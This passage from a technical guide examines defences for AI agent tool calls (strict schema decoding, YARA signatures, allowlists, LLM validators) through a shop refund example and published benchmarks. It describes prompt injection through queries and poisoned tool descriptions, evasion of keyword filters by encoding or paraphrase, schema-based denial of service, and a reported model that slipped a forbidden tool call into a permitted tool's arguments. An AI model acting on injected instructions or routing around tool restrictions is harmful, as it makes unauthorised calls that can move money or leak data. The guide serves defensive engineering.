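where 1[t allowed] equals 1 for a permitted token and 0 for any other. Suppose the shop has a second tool with an `action` field that accepts only "refund" or "void", and treat each word as one token. The model gives a probability of 0.7 to the start of a refusal, 0.2 to "refund" and 0.1 to "void". The permitted tokens add up to 0.3, so "refund" rises to 0.2 / 0.3 = 0.67 and "void" to 0.1 / 0.3 = 0.33, while the refusal falls to zero. "Refund" is still twice as likely as "void", but the model's clear preference for doing neither has disappeared.

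The engine rescales probabilities one token at a time, which can distort the result further. Suppose the schema allows only "refund" and "void", and the tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, breaks "refund" into "ref" and "und", and "refuse" into "ref" and "use". Without the mask, the model would write "refuse" with probability 0.59, "void" with 0.40 and "refund" with 0.01. The mask allows "ref" because "refund" starts with it, so the engine draws "ref" 60% of the time. The mask then blocks "use", and the only way to finish the word is "refund". The shop therefore issues a refund in 60% of runs, whereas rescaling the probabilities of the two complete answers would have given about 2%.

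These numbers are invented, but the problem is general because the mask checks only whether some valid ending exists, regardless of how low a probability the model assigns to it. A developer can avoid this particular problem by choosing permitted values that don't begin like a refusal.

### When the model would have declined

In most applications, the model can decline before the mask applies by answering Ana in plain text instead of starting a tool call. The problem arises when the application forces a call, or when a reason to stop emerges partway through one.

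Providers therefore let models refuse without following the schema. According to Anthropic's *Structured outputs*, a Claude model's safety refusal takes precedence over the schema, and the response carries the stop reason "refusal". The web request still returns a success status code, so a program that checks only that code will try to parse the refusal as data. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* describes a separate `refusal` field for the same purpose. In both cases, the application has to check for a refusal before parsing the response.

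Both exits are for safety refusals, but a shop's agent has many other reasons not to act. Ana might not have given her order number, or she might want a replacement lamp. If the 0.7 in the example stood for "Which order do you mean?", a safety exit probably wouldn't help.

The developer can address this by adding "decline" or "ask_customer" to the schema's permitted actions. The 0.7 probability can then go to one of these values, as long as the model uses them to express its reluctance. OpenAI recommends a similar instruction in the prompt, such as telling the model to return empty parameters or a set sentence when the input doesn't suit the task.

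*The unauthorized tool call problem*, the Answer.AI post about a model that called a tool it had not been offered, also describes what can happen when constrained decoding leaves a model no good alternative. The post reports that OpenAI's models usually run with structured decoding, which stops them from naming a tool outside the list. When a user asked for a forbidden tool, the model tended to call its permitted web-reading tool instead and write the forbidden call in place of the web address. That call would presumably fail, but if both tools moved money, a redirected call could succeed and do the wrong thing.

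### What the strict modes accept and promise

Each provider supports a different subset of JSON Schema, as dottxt's *Providers comparison* points out, so the choice of provider determines which of the shop's rules the mask can enforce. OpenAI and Anthropic document their subsets in the most detail.

| Feature | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared fields | the schema has to be closed | the schema has to be closed |
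| Optional fields | none, but a field may accept null | up to 24 per request |
| Minimum and maximum for numbers | yes | no |
| Patterns for text | yes | simple ones |
| Maximum text length | absent from the list of supported keywords | no |
| Number of items in an array | minimum and maximum | only a minimum of 0 or 1 |
| Size limits | 5,000 fields, 10 levels of nesting | 20 strict tools per request, 180 seconds to compile |

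The tightened refund schema from the previous section fails under Anthropic's strict mode because it caps `amount` at 100 and limits `reason` to 200 characters. The developer would have to remove both limits from the schema and enforce them in a later check. Anthropic's SDK helpers can transform schemas that contain unsupported constraints. OpenAI's mode accepts the cap on `amount` and the pattern for `order_id`, but its support for the length limit on `reason` is doubtful. Both companies return an error for an unsupported keyword, so the developer doesn't unknowingly rely on a limit that isn't enforced.

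Google has expanded the Gemini API's schema support to include `minimum`, `maximum`, `anyOf`, `additionalProperties` and references for recursive schemas, according to *Improving Structured Outputs in the Gemini API*. Google warns that the API may still reject a very large or deeply nested schema. A user on Google's developer forum complains in *Please document allowed schema complexity* that this warning is too vague and leaves developers to find the limit by trial and error. The company behind Outlines, dottxt, says in *Supported JSON Schema Features* that its products support most of the 2020-12 edition of JSON Schema and fail any request with an unsupported keyword.

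OpenAI says that the model will always produce responses that match the schema, and Google's *Structured outputs* describes responses that adhere to the developer's schema. According to Anthropic's *Strict tool use*, strict mode guarantees that tool inputs match the schema and that the tool's name is valid, which prevents calls to tools that the model was never offered.

Anthropic's documentation also lists exceptions to strict mode's guarantees, including refusals, truncated output and the capitalisation of listed values. The first letter after a space is the most likely to change case. If the shop allowed only reasons from a fixed list, "Cracked shade" could come back as "Cracked Shade" with no error. A validator that compares the text exactly would then reject a harmless call. Anthropic advises developers to ignore case when they compare such values.

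Some of the most powerful tools also don't support strict mode. Anthropic's toolsets for operating a computer and a web browser reject the setting. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes custom tools, which take free-form text instead of an object with a JSON schema. A developer who needs to check the input to these tools has to do it another way.

Listing Ana's own orders in the schema would block call E, but every customer would then need a new schema, and the provider would have to compile each one. Anthropic warns of extra delay the first time a customer uses a schema. It also stores compiled grammars for up to 24 hours, separately from the conversation, and therefore forbids protected health information in listed values and patterns. This is no problem for a lamp shop, but a pharmacy subject to American health-privacy law couldn't list a patient's prescriptions this way. OpenAI limits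 a schema to 1,000 listed values in total, which is plenty for one customer's orders but too few for a whole shop's.

### How much of a schema the engines enforce

OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) reported a score of 100% with the new feature on the company's own tests of complex schemas, compared with less than 40% for an older model, gpt-4-0613. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of constrained decoding, because OpenAI had also trained the newer model on complex schemas. It also excludes schemas that the feature would have refused.

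*JSONSchemaBench* measures both parts. Geng and colleagues collected 9,558 schemas from real software, including descriptions of functions for models to call, Kubernetes configuration files, and thousands of files from GitHub. They tested four open engines, as well as OpenAI and Gemini, on these schemas. The open engines all ran the same small model, Llama-3.2-1B, which produced one output per schema. An ordinary validator then checked each output.

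The benchmark measures two kinds of coverage that a vendor's claim may not distinguish. Declared coverage is the share of schemas that an engine accepts without an error. Empirical coverage is the share that it accepts and for which its output passes the validator. The compliance rate is empirical coverage divided by declared coverage, or the share of accepted schemas for which the output passes. The table gives the results for function-call schemas, which are mostly simple, and for GitHub schemas with 100 to 500 fields.

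| Engine | Function calls: accepted | Function calls: valid output | Large GitHub schemas: accepted | Large GitHub schemas: valid output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 100% | 90% | 100% | 13% |
| Guidance | 98% | 96% | 60% | 41% |
| llama.cpp | 98% | 95% | 61% | 39% |
| Outlines | 99% | 95% | 47% | 3% |
| XGrammar | 100% | 93% | 69% | 28% |
| OpenAI | 89% | 89% | 9% | 9% |
| Gemini | 86% | 86% | under 1% | not reported |

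For tool calls, the left half of the table matters most. Without constraints, a very small model got nine in ten function calls right, so the engines had little to fix. The right half mostly shows which engines reject schemas or run out of time. OpenAI accepted 9% of the large schemas and produced valid output for practically all of those. Its compliance rate was between 92% and 100% across all the collections reported for it. Outlines did badly on the large schemas mainly because it timed out. The limits were 40 seconds for compiling and another 40 for generating, but some features that Outlines supports took it up to ten minutes.

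The official JSON Schema test suite provides a second test that is more informative about security. It covers 45 features of the language and pairs each schema with valid and invalid examples. An engine can fail to compile the schema, block valid output (over-constraining), or allow invalid output (under-constraining). The table shows the number of features on which each type of failure occurred at least once.

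| Engine | Refused to compile | Over-constrained | Under-constrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines | 42 | 16 | 8 |
| llama.cpp | 37 | 18 | 7 |
| XGrammar | 3 | 5 | 38 |
| Guidance | 25 | 7 | 1 |

XGrammar almost never rejected a schema, but on 38 of the 45 features it allowed some output that the schema forbids. Guidance rejected schemas far more often and under-constrained only one feature. A rejection is irritating but easy to notice. Under-constraining is harder to notice because a capable model usually writes valid output anyway, until somebody manipulates it into doing otherwise. Geng and colleagues accept under-constraining as a legitimate strategy if it is disclosed. For a tool that moves money, rejection seems clearly preferable, and a validator behind the engine would catch most of the invalid output that the engine allows.

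These results date from early 2025, and the engines have changed since. Gemini's poor results predate the keywords Google has added. OpenAI and Gemini ran their own, much stronger models, so their scores aren't directly comparable with the rest. The benchmark's code is in the Guidance project's repository, and Guidance scored best on most measures, so an independent replication would be useful.

Some of the incompatibility remains. In late 2026, Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent providers a tool whose schema used `oneOf`, which requires a value to match exactly one of several alternatives. They report that Gemini and OpenAI's strict mode each refused all 80 requests, although OpenAI's default mode accepted the same schema. A developer who hits this error has to rewrite the schema or turn strict mode off.

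### Complete calls and invented values

Strict mode does solve one problem from the previous section. Most of the commercial models left out an optional field, so a guard and an executor could disagree about its default value. gpt-5.4-mini left a different optional field out of 31 of 40 calls. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz turned on OpenAI's strict mode, every call was complete.

OpenAI's rules make every field in a strict schema required, so the mask prevents the model from closing the object while one is missing. In the earlier example of a refund that needs approval when the `method` is "card", every call would now include a method for the guard to check. The fix is weaker if the developer imitates an optional field by letting it be null. The call can then contain `"method": null`, and the guard and the executor still have to interpret null the same way.

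The researchers didn't test other providers' strict modes. Anthropic's permits optional fields, so the model can presumably still omit them. To keep grammars small, Anthropic advises developers to make fields required and have the model write out the default value. This would also remove the disagreement over defaults.

When every field is required, the model has to fill in each one even if the input doesn't contain the value. OpenAI warns that a model that always tries to follow the schema may make up values if the input is unrelated to it. Suppose Ana complains about her lamp without mentioning an order number, and the application forces a call. After `"order_id": "ord-`, the pattern permits only digits. The model might assign every digit the same low probability, but the formula rescales these probabilities to add up to one. After four draws, the call contains a correctly formatted order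 number that may belong to Ben.

The invented number passes every format check, whereas without the mask the model might have written "unknown" and a validator would have rejected the call. The shop can avoid this by letting `order_id` be null and asking Ana for the number when it is. It still has to check ownership of the order.

### Outside the mask's reach

The mask constrains the structure around a free-text field much more than the text inside it. The model can't close the `reason` string with an unescaped quotation mark and then add an undeclared field, because only the declared structure can follow the string. But the string itself can still contain code, more JSON or instructions aimed at another model, just as it can with a validator.

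Output can also stop too early. Providers limit the number of tokens in a response, and a call that reaches the limit is cut off. Every token up to that point was legal, but the object isn't well-formed. Anthropic and OpenAI both mark such responses as incomplete. The danger comes from software that repairs the cut-off object. When Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz cut a call in the middle of the number 12, the partial-JSON parser in LangChain, a popular agent framework, closed the object and returned 1 instead of 12.

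A refund call cut off inside `amount` would fail validation because `reason` would be missing, but if the cut came inside `reason`, closing the string and the bracket would produce a schema-valid call with only half the complaint. The risk also depends on field order, since if `amount` came last, a $20 refund could become a $2 refund. It is safer to discard any response that the provider marks as incomplete and retry with a higher limit.

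Strict mode also applies only during generation, so a gateway that rewrites the call afterwards can reintroduce anything the mask excluded. A schema supplied by an untrusted party can also steer the output, because the mask enforces whatever the schema requires.

### The cost of compiling a schema

Constrained decoding can speed up generation. Where the schema allows only one continuation, such as the name of the next required field, the engine can write it without running the model for each token. In tests by Geng and colleagues on function-call schemas, an 8-billion-parameter model took 6.4 milliseconds per token with Guidance, which does this, and 15.4 without constraints. It took about 30 with Outlines and llama.cpp, so the speed-up depends on the engine.

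Compiling is harder to predict. Ten optional fields allow 1,024 combinations of present and absent, and the grammar has to account for all of them. Anthropic estimates that each optional field roughly doubles part of the grammar and that fields with several possible types are especially demanding to compile, which explains the limits in its documentation. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (February 2026) tested Anthropic's strict mode and ran into these limits with larger sets of tools and long delays with smaller ones.

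An attacker can also exploit the work of compiling schemas to cause denial of service, in which the server becomes too busy to answer other users or stops altogether. Anyone who can submit a schema can make the server compile it, and a small schema can produce a huge grammar. In 2025, the developers of vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, and of XGrammar published advisories about such flaws. One flaw in vLLM let an invalid schema crash the server. In XGrammar, a stream of different schemas could use up the machine's memory because the store of compiled grammars had no size limit.

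None of these flaws lets a harmful call past a guard, but they can take down the service that the guard depends on. The risk is small for a company that writes its own schemas and uses a commercial provider. It is greater for a company that runs its own model server and connects it to other people's tools, because those tools supply their own schemas. Such a company can protect itself by updating its engine, limiting the size of schemas and stored grammars, and stopping any compilation that takes too long.

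### Does the answer get worse?

One objection to masking is that it can lower the quality of answers by forcing a model into text it would rarely write, even though in principle it removes only invalid answers. Geng and colleagues give a hypothetical example in which a model would normally write 89,000 in a field that allows only digits. The mask blocks the comma, and the model may then add an extra zero and output 890000, which is valid under the schema but ten times too large.

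Evidence is mixed on whether format restrictions harm reasoning. Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that they made models worse at it. Will Kurt replied on dottxt's blog that the drop came from inadequate prompts and badly designed schemas. His employer sells constrained decoding, so his objection calls for some caution, but it can be tested.

Geng and colleagues tested constrained decoding on three tasks, using Kurt's prompts and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Accuracy at joining the last letters of several names was 50.7% without constraints and 51.2–54.0% with them, depending on the engine. The corresponding figures were 52.6% and 52.6–55.9% for tracking objects as people swap them, and 80.1% and 81.6–83.8% for school mathematics. No engine lowered accuracy on any task, although several of the gains are small enough to be noise. Guidance did best, which the researchers attribute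 to how it handles the boundary between the prompt and the answer.

All three tasks had a reasoning field before the answer field. A schema that puts the answer first could easily do worse, because the model has to answer before it has reasoned. The order in which a provider outputs the fields therefore matters. OpenAI follows the order in the schema, as does Google for Gemini 2.5 and later models. Anthropic outputs all required fields first, so an optional `reasoning` field at the top of the schema comes after a required answer field.

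Making the field required corrects the order, but Anthropic warns that a field asking for step-by-step reasoning can trigger a refusal. It recommends asking for a short explanation instead. Its models can also reason before they answer, in a separate part of the response that the grammar doesn't constrain.

None of these puzzles tests whether a model picks the right tool or the right order number, so they provide little evidence about tool calls. The closest evidence is Ronacher's experience with the Pi coding agent, where Anthropic's strict mode eliminated the invented fields but improved only the form of the calls.

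### The six calls in strict mode

Suppose the shop turns on strict mode for `refund_order`, with a closed schema and all three fields required. The table shows which of the six calls the model could still write.

| Call | Possible in strict mode? |
|---|---|
| Control | yes |
| A: amount of the wrong type | no, because only a number fits |
| B: undeclared e-mail field | no, because the schema is closed |
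| C: `order_id` twice | no, because each field has one fixed place |
| D: code fragment in `reason` | yes |
| E: another customer's order | yes, unless the schema lists only Ana's orders |
| F: JSON text in `reason` | yes |

A validator with the same closed schema also stops A and B. Strict mode stops call C as well, at least at OpenAI and Anthropic, where the fields come in a fixed order. To do the same, an engine that accepts fields in any order would have to track which ones the model has already written. The gain is smaller than it seems, because none of the ten models that Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested wrote a repeated key into the call itself, even without strict mode. In their experiments, repeated keys at that level came from someone who could rewrite the call in transit, where a mask has no effect.

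The control passes without trouble, and strict mode would never block a legitimate complaint for its punctuation.

Strict mode also gives the shop less information. When a validator rejects call B, the shop can log the unexpected field, but under strict mode the model generates a call without that field, so the log has no record of the attempt. For call C, the model has to output a single order number, and if an injected instruction leads it to choose Ben's, the result is call E.

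A developer who hosts the model could recover some of this information by logging how much probability the mask removes at each step. In the refusal example the mask removed 0.7, which is a good reason for a person to review the call before it transfers any money. Customers of a commercial strict mode generally can't see that number, and they receive a valid call whether the model gave it a probability near one or near zero.

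## Signature detection

A signature is a fixed pattern that marks matching text as suspect. Because it checks the text itself, it can stop the code fragment in call D, which gets past both a closed schema and strict mode. The shop could write a signature for this fragment in one line.

A signature describes something harmful, often without regard to the field it appears in. A collection of signatures is therefore a blocklist, and it lets through harmful values that nobody anticipated. A schema rule can use the same notation, but it describes what one field may contain and rejects anything else. An allowlist names the permitted tools, web addresses or order numbers, and the guard refuses all others. Like a signature, a trained classifier looks for harmful text, but its criteria come from labelled examples, which makes its decisions harder to explain or correct than those of a written rule.

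### Rules for the refund calls

Most signatures are regular expressions, a compact notation for describing strings. The expression `\$\([^)]+\)` matches a dollar sign and an opening bracket, then at least one other character, then a closing bracket. YARA, a pattern-matching tool that malware analysts use, puts such expressions into named rules. As NVIDIA's *Agentic Security* explains, a YARA rule combines a set of strings to look for with a Boolean expression that sets the rule's logic. A rule for call D could be this short:

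```text
rule shell_substitution
{
    strings:
        $fragment = /\$\([^)]+\)/
    condition:
        $fragment
}
```

The control passes because its dollar sign comes before a digit. The rule can still produce a false positive when a customer pastes a negative amount from a statement, because accountants sometimes write these as `$(20)`.

Call C needs a rule about structure. A regular expression could search for two copies of `"order_id"`, but it would also flag a harmless call that refunds a list of orders, each with its own `order_id`. To distinguish the two, the rule has to know which object each name belongs to, and that takes a parser. Python's JSON parser can pass every name and value in an object to a function before it discards any copies:

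```python
import json

def reject_repeats(pairs):
    names = [name for name, value in pairs]
    if len(names) != len(set(names)):
        raise ValueError("repeated key")
    return dict(pairs)

call = json.loads(text, object_pairs_hook=reject_repeats)
```

Without that function, the parser would return only the last `order_id`, and a later check could not detect the duplicate. False positives should be rare, since models and other software seldom repeat a name when they write JSON.

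The table adds a third rule, a pattern for e-mail addresses of the kind that data-loss filters use.

| Call | Code fragment | Repeated key | E-mail address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | pass | pass | pass |
| A: amount of the wrong type | pass | pass | pass |
| B: undeclared e-mail field | pass | pass | **stop** |
| C: `order_id` twice | pass | **stop** | pass |
| D: code fragment in `reason` | **stop** | pass | pass |
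| E: another customer's order | pass | pass | pass |
| F: JSON text in `reason` | pass | pass | pass |

A signature that bans curly brackets would stop call F, and so would the same ban in a schema. Call A is a type error, which a schema handles better. Call E contains nothing a signature could usefully match, because a rule against "ord-2002" would also block Ben's own refund.

### Before or after parsing

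A filter can search the raw text of a call, the values a parser extracts from it, or a canonical form (a single agreed way to write the object). The same rule can give different results on each.

In call F, which is harmless, a backslash precedes each quotation mark inside `reason` in the raw text, so a search for `"amount": 200` finds nothing. The same search succeeds after the parser removes the backslashes. A filter on raw text can also miss an escaped name that the executor's parser decodes.

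Searching the parsed values avoids that problem but hides the repeated key in call C, because the parser has usually dropped one copy by then. A sensible order is to check for repeated names during parsing, write the call out in canonical form and run the other patterns on that. The result is still a poor guide to what the executor will do if it receives the original bytes instead of the canonical form.

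Signature detection can miss a command disguised in shell notation, even after the JSON is decoded. *AgentTrust* (Yang, 2026) describes an open-source guard that rewrites shell commands into plainer forms and searches both the original and the rewritten versions. In a test with 630 actions, about 95 of them disguised, turning off the rewriting raised the miss rate from 6.4% to 15.7%. Turning it off made no difference on a second set of 300 actions, because few of them were disguised. A filter can therefore score well simply because the test contains little disguised text.

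Beretta, Carlock and Pease point out in *MCP Tools* that encoded instructions are harder for simple keyword filters to detect. A developer can add decoders for common encodings, but language models can often interpret encoded text themselves, and may understand encodings that the filter doesn't cover.

### Filters in use

NeMo Guardrails, NVIDIA's open-source library of checks for LLM applications, uses YARA rules to detect injected code. Its default rules cover Python, SQL, the template language Jinja, and cross-site scripting, in which an attacker gets a web page to run a script. NVIDIA recommends choosing rules based on where the output goes, such as the SQL rule for text that becomes part of a database query. The defaults have no category for shell commands, so the shop would probably need its own rule for call D. Rules written directly in the configuration override those in the rules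 folder, so a developer who adds one should check that the defaults still run.

According to NVIDIA's *Detecting Injection Attacks with Guardrails*, the check applies to the model's output. Developers can set it to reject any output that contains a match or to remove only the matching text. NVIDIA considers rejection the safest choice and the most appropriate for production. Removal is especially risky for tool calls, because the remaining text could be a valid call that nobody intended. NVIDIA presents the check as one of several layers of defence.

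Such filters can also run centrally. Red Hat's *Enabling AI safety with NeMo Guardrails* describes connecting the library to an MCP gateway, so that a company can define its rules once and apply them to its agents' tool calls at the gateway. The rules can detect sensitive data. CrowdStrike, a security company, advertises a data-loss product that has more than 75 built-in classification rules and can redact account numbers, but its description doesn't include error rates.

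MCP scanners usually run earlier, when a developer installs or reviews a tool. *MCP-DPT* (2026), a survey of defences, describes Cisco's MCP Scanner as combining YARA rules, a language model's judgement and Cisco's own heuristics. Invariant Labs' MCP-Scan inspects client configurations and tool metadata before execution. A scanner that checks only tool descriptions would not flag any of the six test calls, because it doesn't inspect their arguments.

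MCP-Guard (Xing, Qi and colleagues, 2025) is a proxy that filters traffic while the agent runs. The first of its three stages uses seven pattern detectors to look for things like SQL injection, shell commands and sensitive file paths. A high-risk match stops the process there, so the slower later stages don't run.

### Why developers keep using patterns

Patterns take almost no time to run. In Yang's tests on a laptop, a list of 50 regular expressions took a median of 0.05 milliseconds per action, and AgentTrust's full set of 170 rules took 1.72 milliseconds. The pattern stage in MCP-Guard took 1.79 milliseconds. *When MCP Servers Attack* (2025) tested an LLM-based scanner that needed about ten minutes and $0.50 to examine one server. Examining a server is a bigger job than checking a call, but patterns are clearly fast enough for a guard to run on all its traffic.

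Like a schema validator, a pattern always returns the same result for the same input, and prompt injection can't work on it. The system can also log which rule matched. According to NVIDIA's documentation, NeMo Guardrails returns a yes/no flag and a list of detections. If the shop's fragment rule blocks a customer's pasted `$(20)`, a developer can quickly find the cause and change the rule.

Signatures work best against known attacks, because a developer can write a rule for one the same day, without collecting examples or retraining. Xing and colleagues designed their detectors to accept new rules without interrupting the service. An early version of AgentTrust with 22 rules gave the right verdict on 44.3% of Yang's 300 test actions, and the next version, with 68 rules, reached 94.0%. Yang wrote both the rules and the tests, so the increase mainly shows how quickly rules can cover cases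 the author already has in mind.

New rules also need testing on harmless data. *Mining the YARA Ecosystem* (2026) tests shared malware rules against malware and against files from fresh Windows installations and popular applications. The shop could similarly test a new rule on last year's legitimate refund calls before letting it block anything.

### Blocklists and allowlists

*Blue Teaming Function-Calling Agents* (Dolcetti, Zizzo and Maffeis, January 2026) tested eight defences for models that call functions. One is close to an allowlist, and its results suggest when a list of permitted items is a better choice than a list of attacks. None of the eight is a regular expression or a YARA rule.

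The researchers used four small open models: Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.2 3B, Granite 3.2 8B and Granite 3.3 8B. Each model had 172 tasks in which it had to choose the right function from several and fill in its arguments. Without an attack, the models made the correct call in 66–92% of the tasks. The attacker tried to make them call a function that deletes a database table.

Putting the attacker's instruction in the user's query worked in 56–94% of attempts on three models and never on Granite 3.3. Adding it to the tools' descriptions worked in 12–95% of attempts, depending on the model. Splitting it between the descriptions and the tools' code worked in 74% of attempts on Qwen3 and at most 2% on the other models.

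Three of the defences change what the model reads. In description rewriting, a second model writes new tool descriptions from the tools' code. This reduced the success rate of both attacks on tools to zero for all four models but barely affected injection through the query. Disguising the names of tools and variables reduced the third attack's success rate on Qwen3 from 74% to 35%, but the success rate of poisoned descriptions on Granite 3.2 rose from 12% to 28%. Another defence chooses the tool whose text is most similar to the query. It lowered the success rate of poisoned descriptions on Qwen3 from 95% to 21% but raised it on Granite 3.3 from 51% to 99%.

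The other five defences try to detect the attack. Four use a language model as the detector, and their results varied widely:

| LLM-based detector | Attacks through the query caught | Attacks through tools caught | Harmless cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for an attack in the query | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Looks for an attack in the tools | 22% | 100% | 22% |
| Compares the query with the call | 41–93% | 8–76% | 11–13% |
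| Compares the query with the tool list | 100% | 40–43% | 47% |

The fifth attaches a tag, computed with a secret key, to the name of every legitimate tool. The application blocks any call whose tool name lacks a valid tag. This blocked every call to the malicious function. It also blocked 1–3% of harmless calls on three of the models and 50% on Llama 3.2, which often failed to copy the tag exactly.

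A plain list of approved tool names would have blocked the same function without requiring the model to copy anything. The tag offers more protection if a hostile server reuses an approved name. Both methods can block a malicious tool that nobody has seen before, whereas a blocklist would need a pattern for it. But `refund_order` is an approved tool, so neither method would stop call E.

Dolcetti and colleagues conclude that the defences aren't yet ready for real-world use. Their models are small by 2026 standards, and a stronger model would probably copy the tags more reliably.

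Incomplete allowlists also cause false alarms. One MCP-Guard detector checks references to outside servers against a list of permitted ones. In tests by Xing and colleagues, it found 99% of the attacks it was meant to catch, but about one in nine of its alarms was false. The shop can easily keep a complete list of its tools and of Ana's orders, but not of every acceptable complaint about a lamp. For `reason`, it therefore has to choose between a list of stock reasons and a blocklist.

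### How many attacks the patterns catch

Several evaluations measure pattern rules on their own, though on different material. Yang tests them on proposed agent actions, which are the closest match to tool calls. Xing and colleagues use attack samples placed in tool data, plus harmless tool descriptions. *Machine Learning-Based Detection of MCP Attacks* (Mattsson, Nyberg and colleagues, 2026) and *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (King, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) both run Cisco's YARA rules on the descriptions that MCP servers publish. *RuntimeTickets* (2026) covers agent skills, which are packages of instructions and files that extend what an agent can do. It measures the stage that two skill scanners run before any language model.

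| Rules | Harmful items caught | Harmless items flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 50 regular expressions (Yang) | 11.6% | 0% |
| AgentTrust, 170 rules (Yang) | 94.6% | 2.3% |
| MCP-Guard's pattern stage (Xing and colleagues) | 38.9% | about 0.6% |
| Cisco's YARA rules (Mattsson and colleagues) | 20.8% | 6.4% |
| Cisco's YARA rules (King and colleagues) | 15.9% | 16.3% |
| Cisco's skill scanner, static stage (*RuntimeTickets*) | 33.3% | 18.3% |
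| SkillSpector, static stage (*RuntimeTickets*) | 53.3% | 45.0% |

AgentTrust's result is the outlier, and it comes from a single author's own benchmark. Yang's second set, of 630 actions, gives similar figures, but when an action exposed a missing rule, Yang added the rule and kept the action in the test. The result is therefore better evidence about known attacks than about new ones.

Wording is one of several causes of the low figures. Cisco's rule for coercive instructions matches particular phrases, and King and colleagues found that it missed paraphrases with the same meaning. Mattsson and colleagues trained a classifier on tool descriptions and found that words such as "must", "should" and "will" counted strongly towards a malicious classification, while "delete" and "execute" weren't among the most influential. It is hard to write signatures for words like "must" because legitimate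 tool descriptions also use them to instruct the model.

Their trained classifiers got all 142 test descriptions right, while the YARA rules caught 10 of 48 malicious ones. This comparison probably overstates the classifiers' advantage. All the malicious descriptions came from one research dataset and the harmless ones from public code repositories, so a classifier could score well by learning the style of each source. The researchers also left Cisco's rules unmodified to show what happens without maintenance.

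Scanners can also miss threats in parts of a server they don't analyse. King and colleagues built 82 malicious versions of MCP servers, and 52 of them changed only the server's behaviour. The published tool list stayed identical to the original, so no rule for descriptions could have caught them. The scanner in *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) detected 367 of 491 poisoned tool samples but none of seven vulnerable JavaScript servers, because its static analysis couldn't handle the language.

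When Xing and colleagues tested each of MCP-Guard's detectors on its own class of attack, the detectors found 98.6% of attacks on average. Together, they found only 38.9% of the attacks in the mixed set, presumably because many of those attacks belonged to no detector's class or used different wording.

All of these tests use fixed attacks. NVIDIA publishes its default rules, and anyone can download other open-source filters, so an adaptive attacker can try different wordings in private until one passes. Detection rates against such an attacker would probably be lower.

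### When harmless text matches

Blocking too much is as common a problem as missing attacks. *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) ran YARA rules on agent skills and set the alarm threshold on separate development data. The rules still flagged 49 of 60 harmless skills. In the development data, harmless skills triggered more matches on average than malicious ones (106 against 60), and the medians were almost equal, so no threshold could separate the two groups well. A long, legitimate skill for managing servers contains many commands that also appear in attacks.

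Rules written for one setting can fail completely in another. Falco is an open-source program that monitors other software on a Linux machine and raises an alarm when its activity matches a rule. King and colleagues applied Falco's default rules to their recorded agent sessions, and at least one rule fired in every session, harmful or not. The rules treat starting a shell or creating a hidden file as suspicious, which makes sense on a server that rarely does either, but the coding agent did both as part of its normal work.

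The 16.3% false positive rate for Cisco's scanner in the same study may overstate the scanner's errors, because the comparison group included sessions in which an attack was present but had no effect. Some of the alarms counted as false may have been correct warnings about a malicious tool.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (2026) examined 67,453 records of skills that three scanners had checked. At least one scanner had flagged 52.8% of the records, and the scanners' flags overlapped very little. SkillSpector flagged 48.7%, and VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, flagged 7.75%. These figures don't show which scanner was right, but no review team could investigate half of a public collection by hand. *SkillGate* (2026) therefore uses pattern matches only to decide which passages a language model should examine, and accepts files without a match as safe.

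### One alarm in a hundred

Even a fairly accurate rule produces mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose the shop's agents make a million calls, of which 100 are harmful, and a rule detects 90% of harmful calls with a false positive rate of 1%. It correctly flags 90 harmful calls, but it also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless calls, which is 9,999 false alarms. Only 90 of the 10,089 alarms, or about 0.9%, are real.

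With *d* for the detection rate, *f* for the false positive rate and *h* for the harmful share of calls, the general formula is

```text
share of alarms that are real = d·h / (d·h + f·(1 − h))
```

Raising the detection rate would hardly help, because even if the rule caught all 100 attacks, real alarms would still make up only 1% of the total. If it caught 90% of them, the false positive rate would have to fall to about 0.009%, or one in 11,000 harmless calls, for half the alarms to be real. At AgentTrust's measured rates, the shop would get about 95 real alarms and 23,000 false ones.

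Few tests are large enough to confirm a rate that low. The list of 50 regular expressions had no false positives in either of Yang's test sets, but the larger set contains only 188 safe actions. Zero errors in 188 cases is statistically compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%, or 16,000 false alarms in a million calls.

When attacks are rare, a filter's misses can also look unimportant. *Same Name, Different Server* (2026) checked 120 files that a pattern-based scanner hadn't flagged and found a real issue in two, which it reports as a miss rate of 1.7%. This is the share of unflagged files that have a problem, and the share of problems that the scanner fails to flag could be much higher. In the shop's million calls, a filter that flagged nothing would miss every attack, yet only 0.01% of the unflagged calls would contain harmful content.

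The effect of false alarms depends on how the shop handles them. If a person spends one minute on each alarm, the 10,089 alarms take 168 hours. If the guard instead prompts the model to rewrite `reason` without the matched fragment, 9,999 harmless calls are briefly delayed, and Ana probably won't notice. The repeated-key rule avoids most of this review time and delay because ordinary calls almost never trigger it, so the shop can reject every match.

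## LLM-based validators

An LLM-based validator usually reads some of the conversation along with the call, so it can try to determine whether Ana asked for a refund. A signature can't do this, although it can find the code fragment in call D.

Of the three main defences, only LLM validators can evaluate what a tool call means, but they are also the only ones an attacker can persuade with text.

### Inputs, verdicts and what follows

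LLM-based validators differ most in their input. Some receive only the call. Others also receive the user's request, so they can check whether the call serves it. A third group receives the whole history, including the agent's reasoning and earlier tool results. These validators can trace where a value came from, but they also read anything an attacker has inserted into that history. A validator's input limits what it can catch. For example, the query-only detector that Dolcetti and colleagues tested missed every attack in the tools.

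The verdict can be a label such as "safe" or "unsafe", a score, or a label with reasons. A score lets the developer choose a threshold to balance missed attacks against false alarms. Reasons help human reviewers, but the model needs extra time to write them.

When the guard flags a call, it can end the task, refuse only that call, ask a person, or return the objection to the agent for another try. *ToolSafe* (Mou, Xue et al., 2026) tested the last option. Harmful calls fell by 65% on average, and completion of legitimate tasks under prompt injection improved by about 10%. Completion probably improved because an agent diverted by an injection can return to its original task if it learns what went wrong.

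### Classifiers, judges and goal checks

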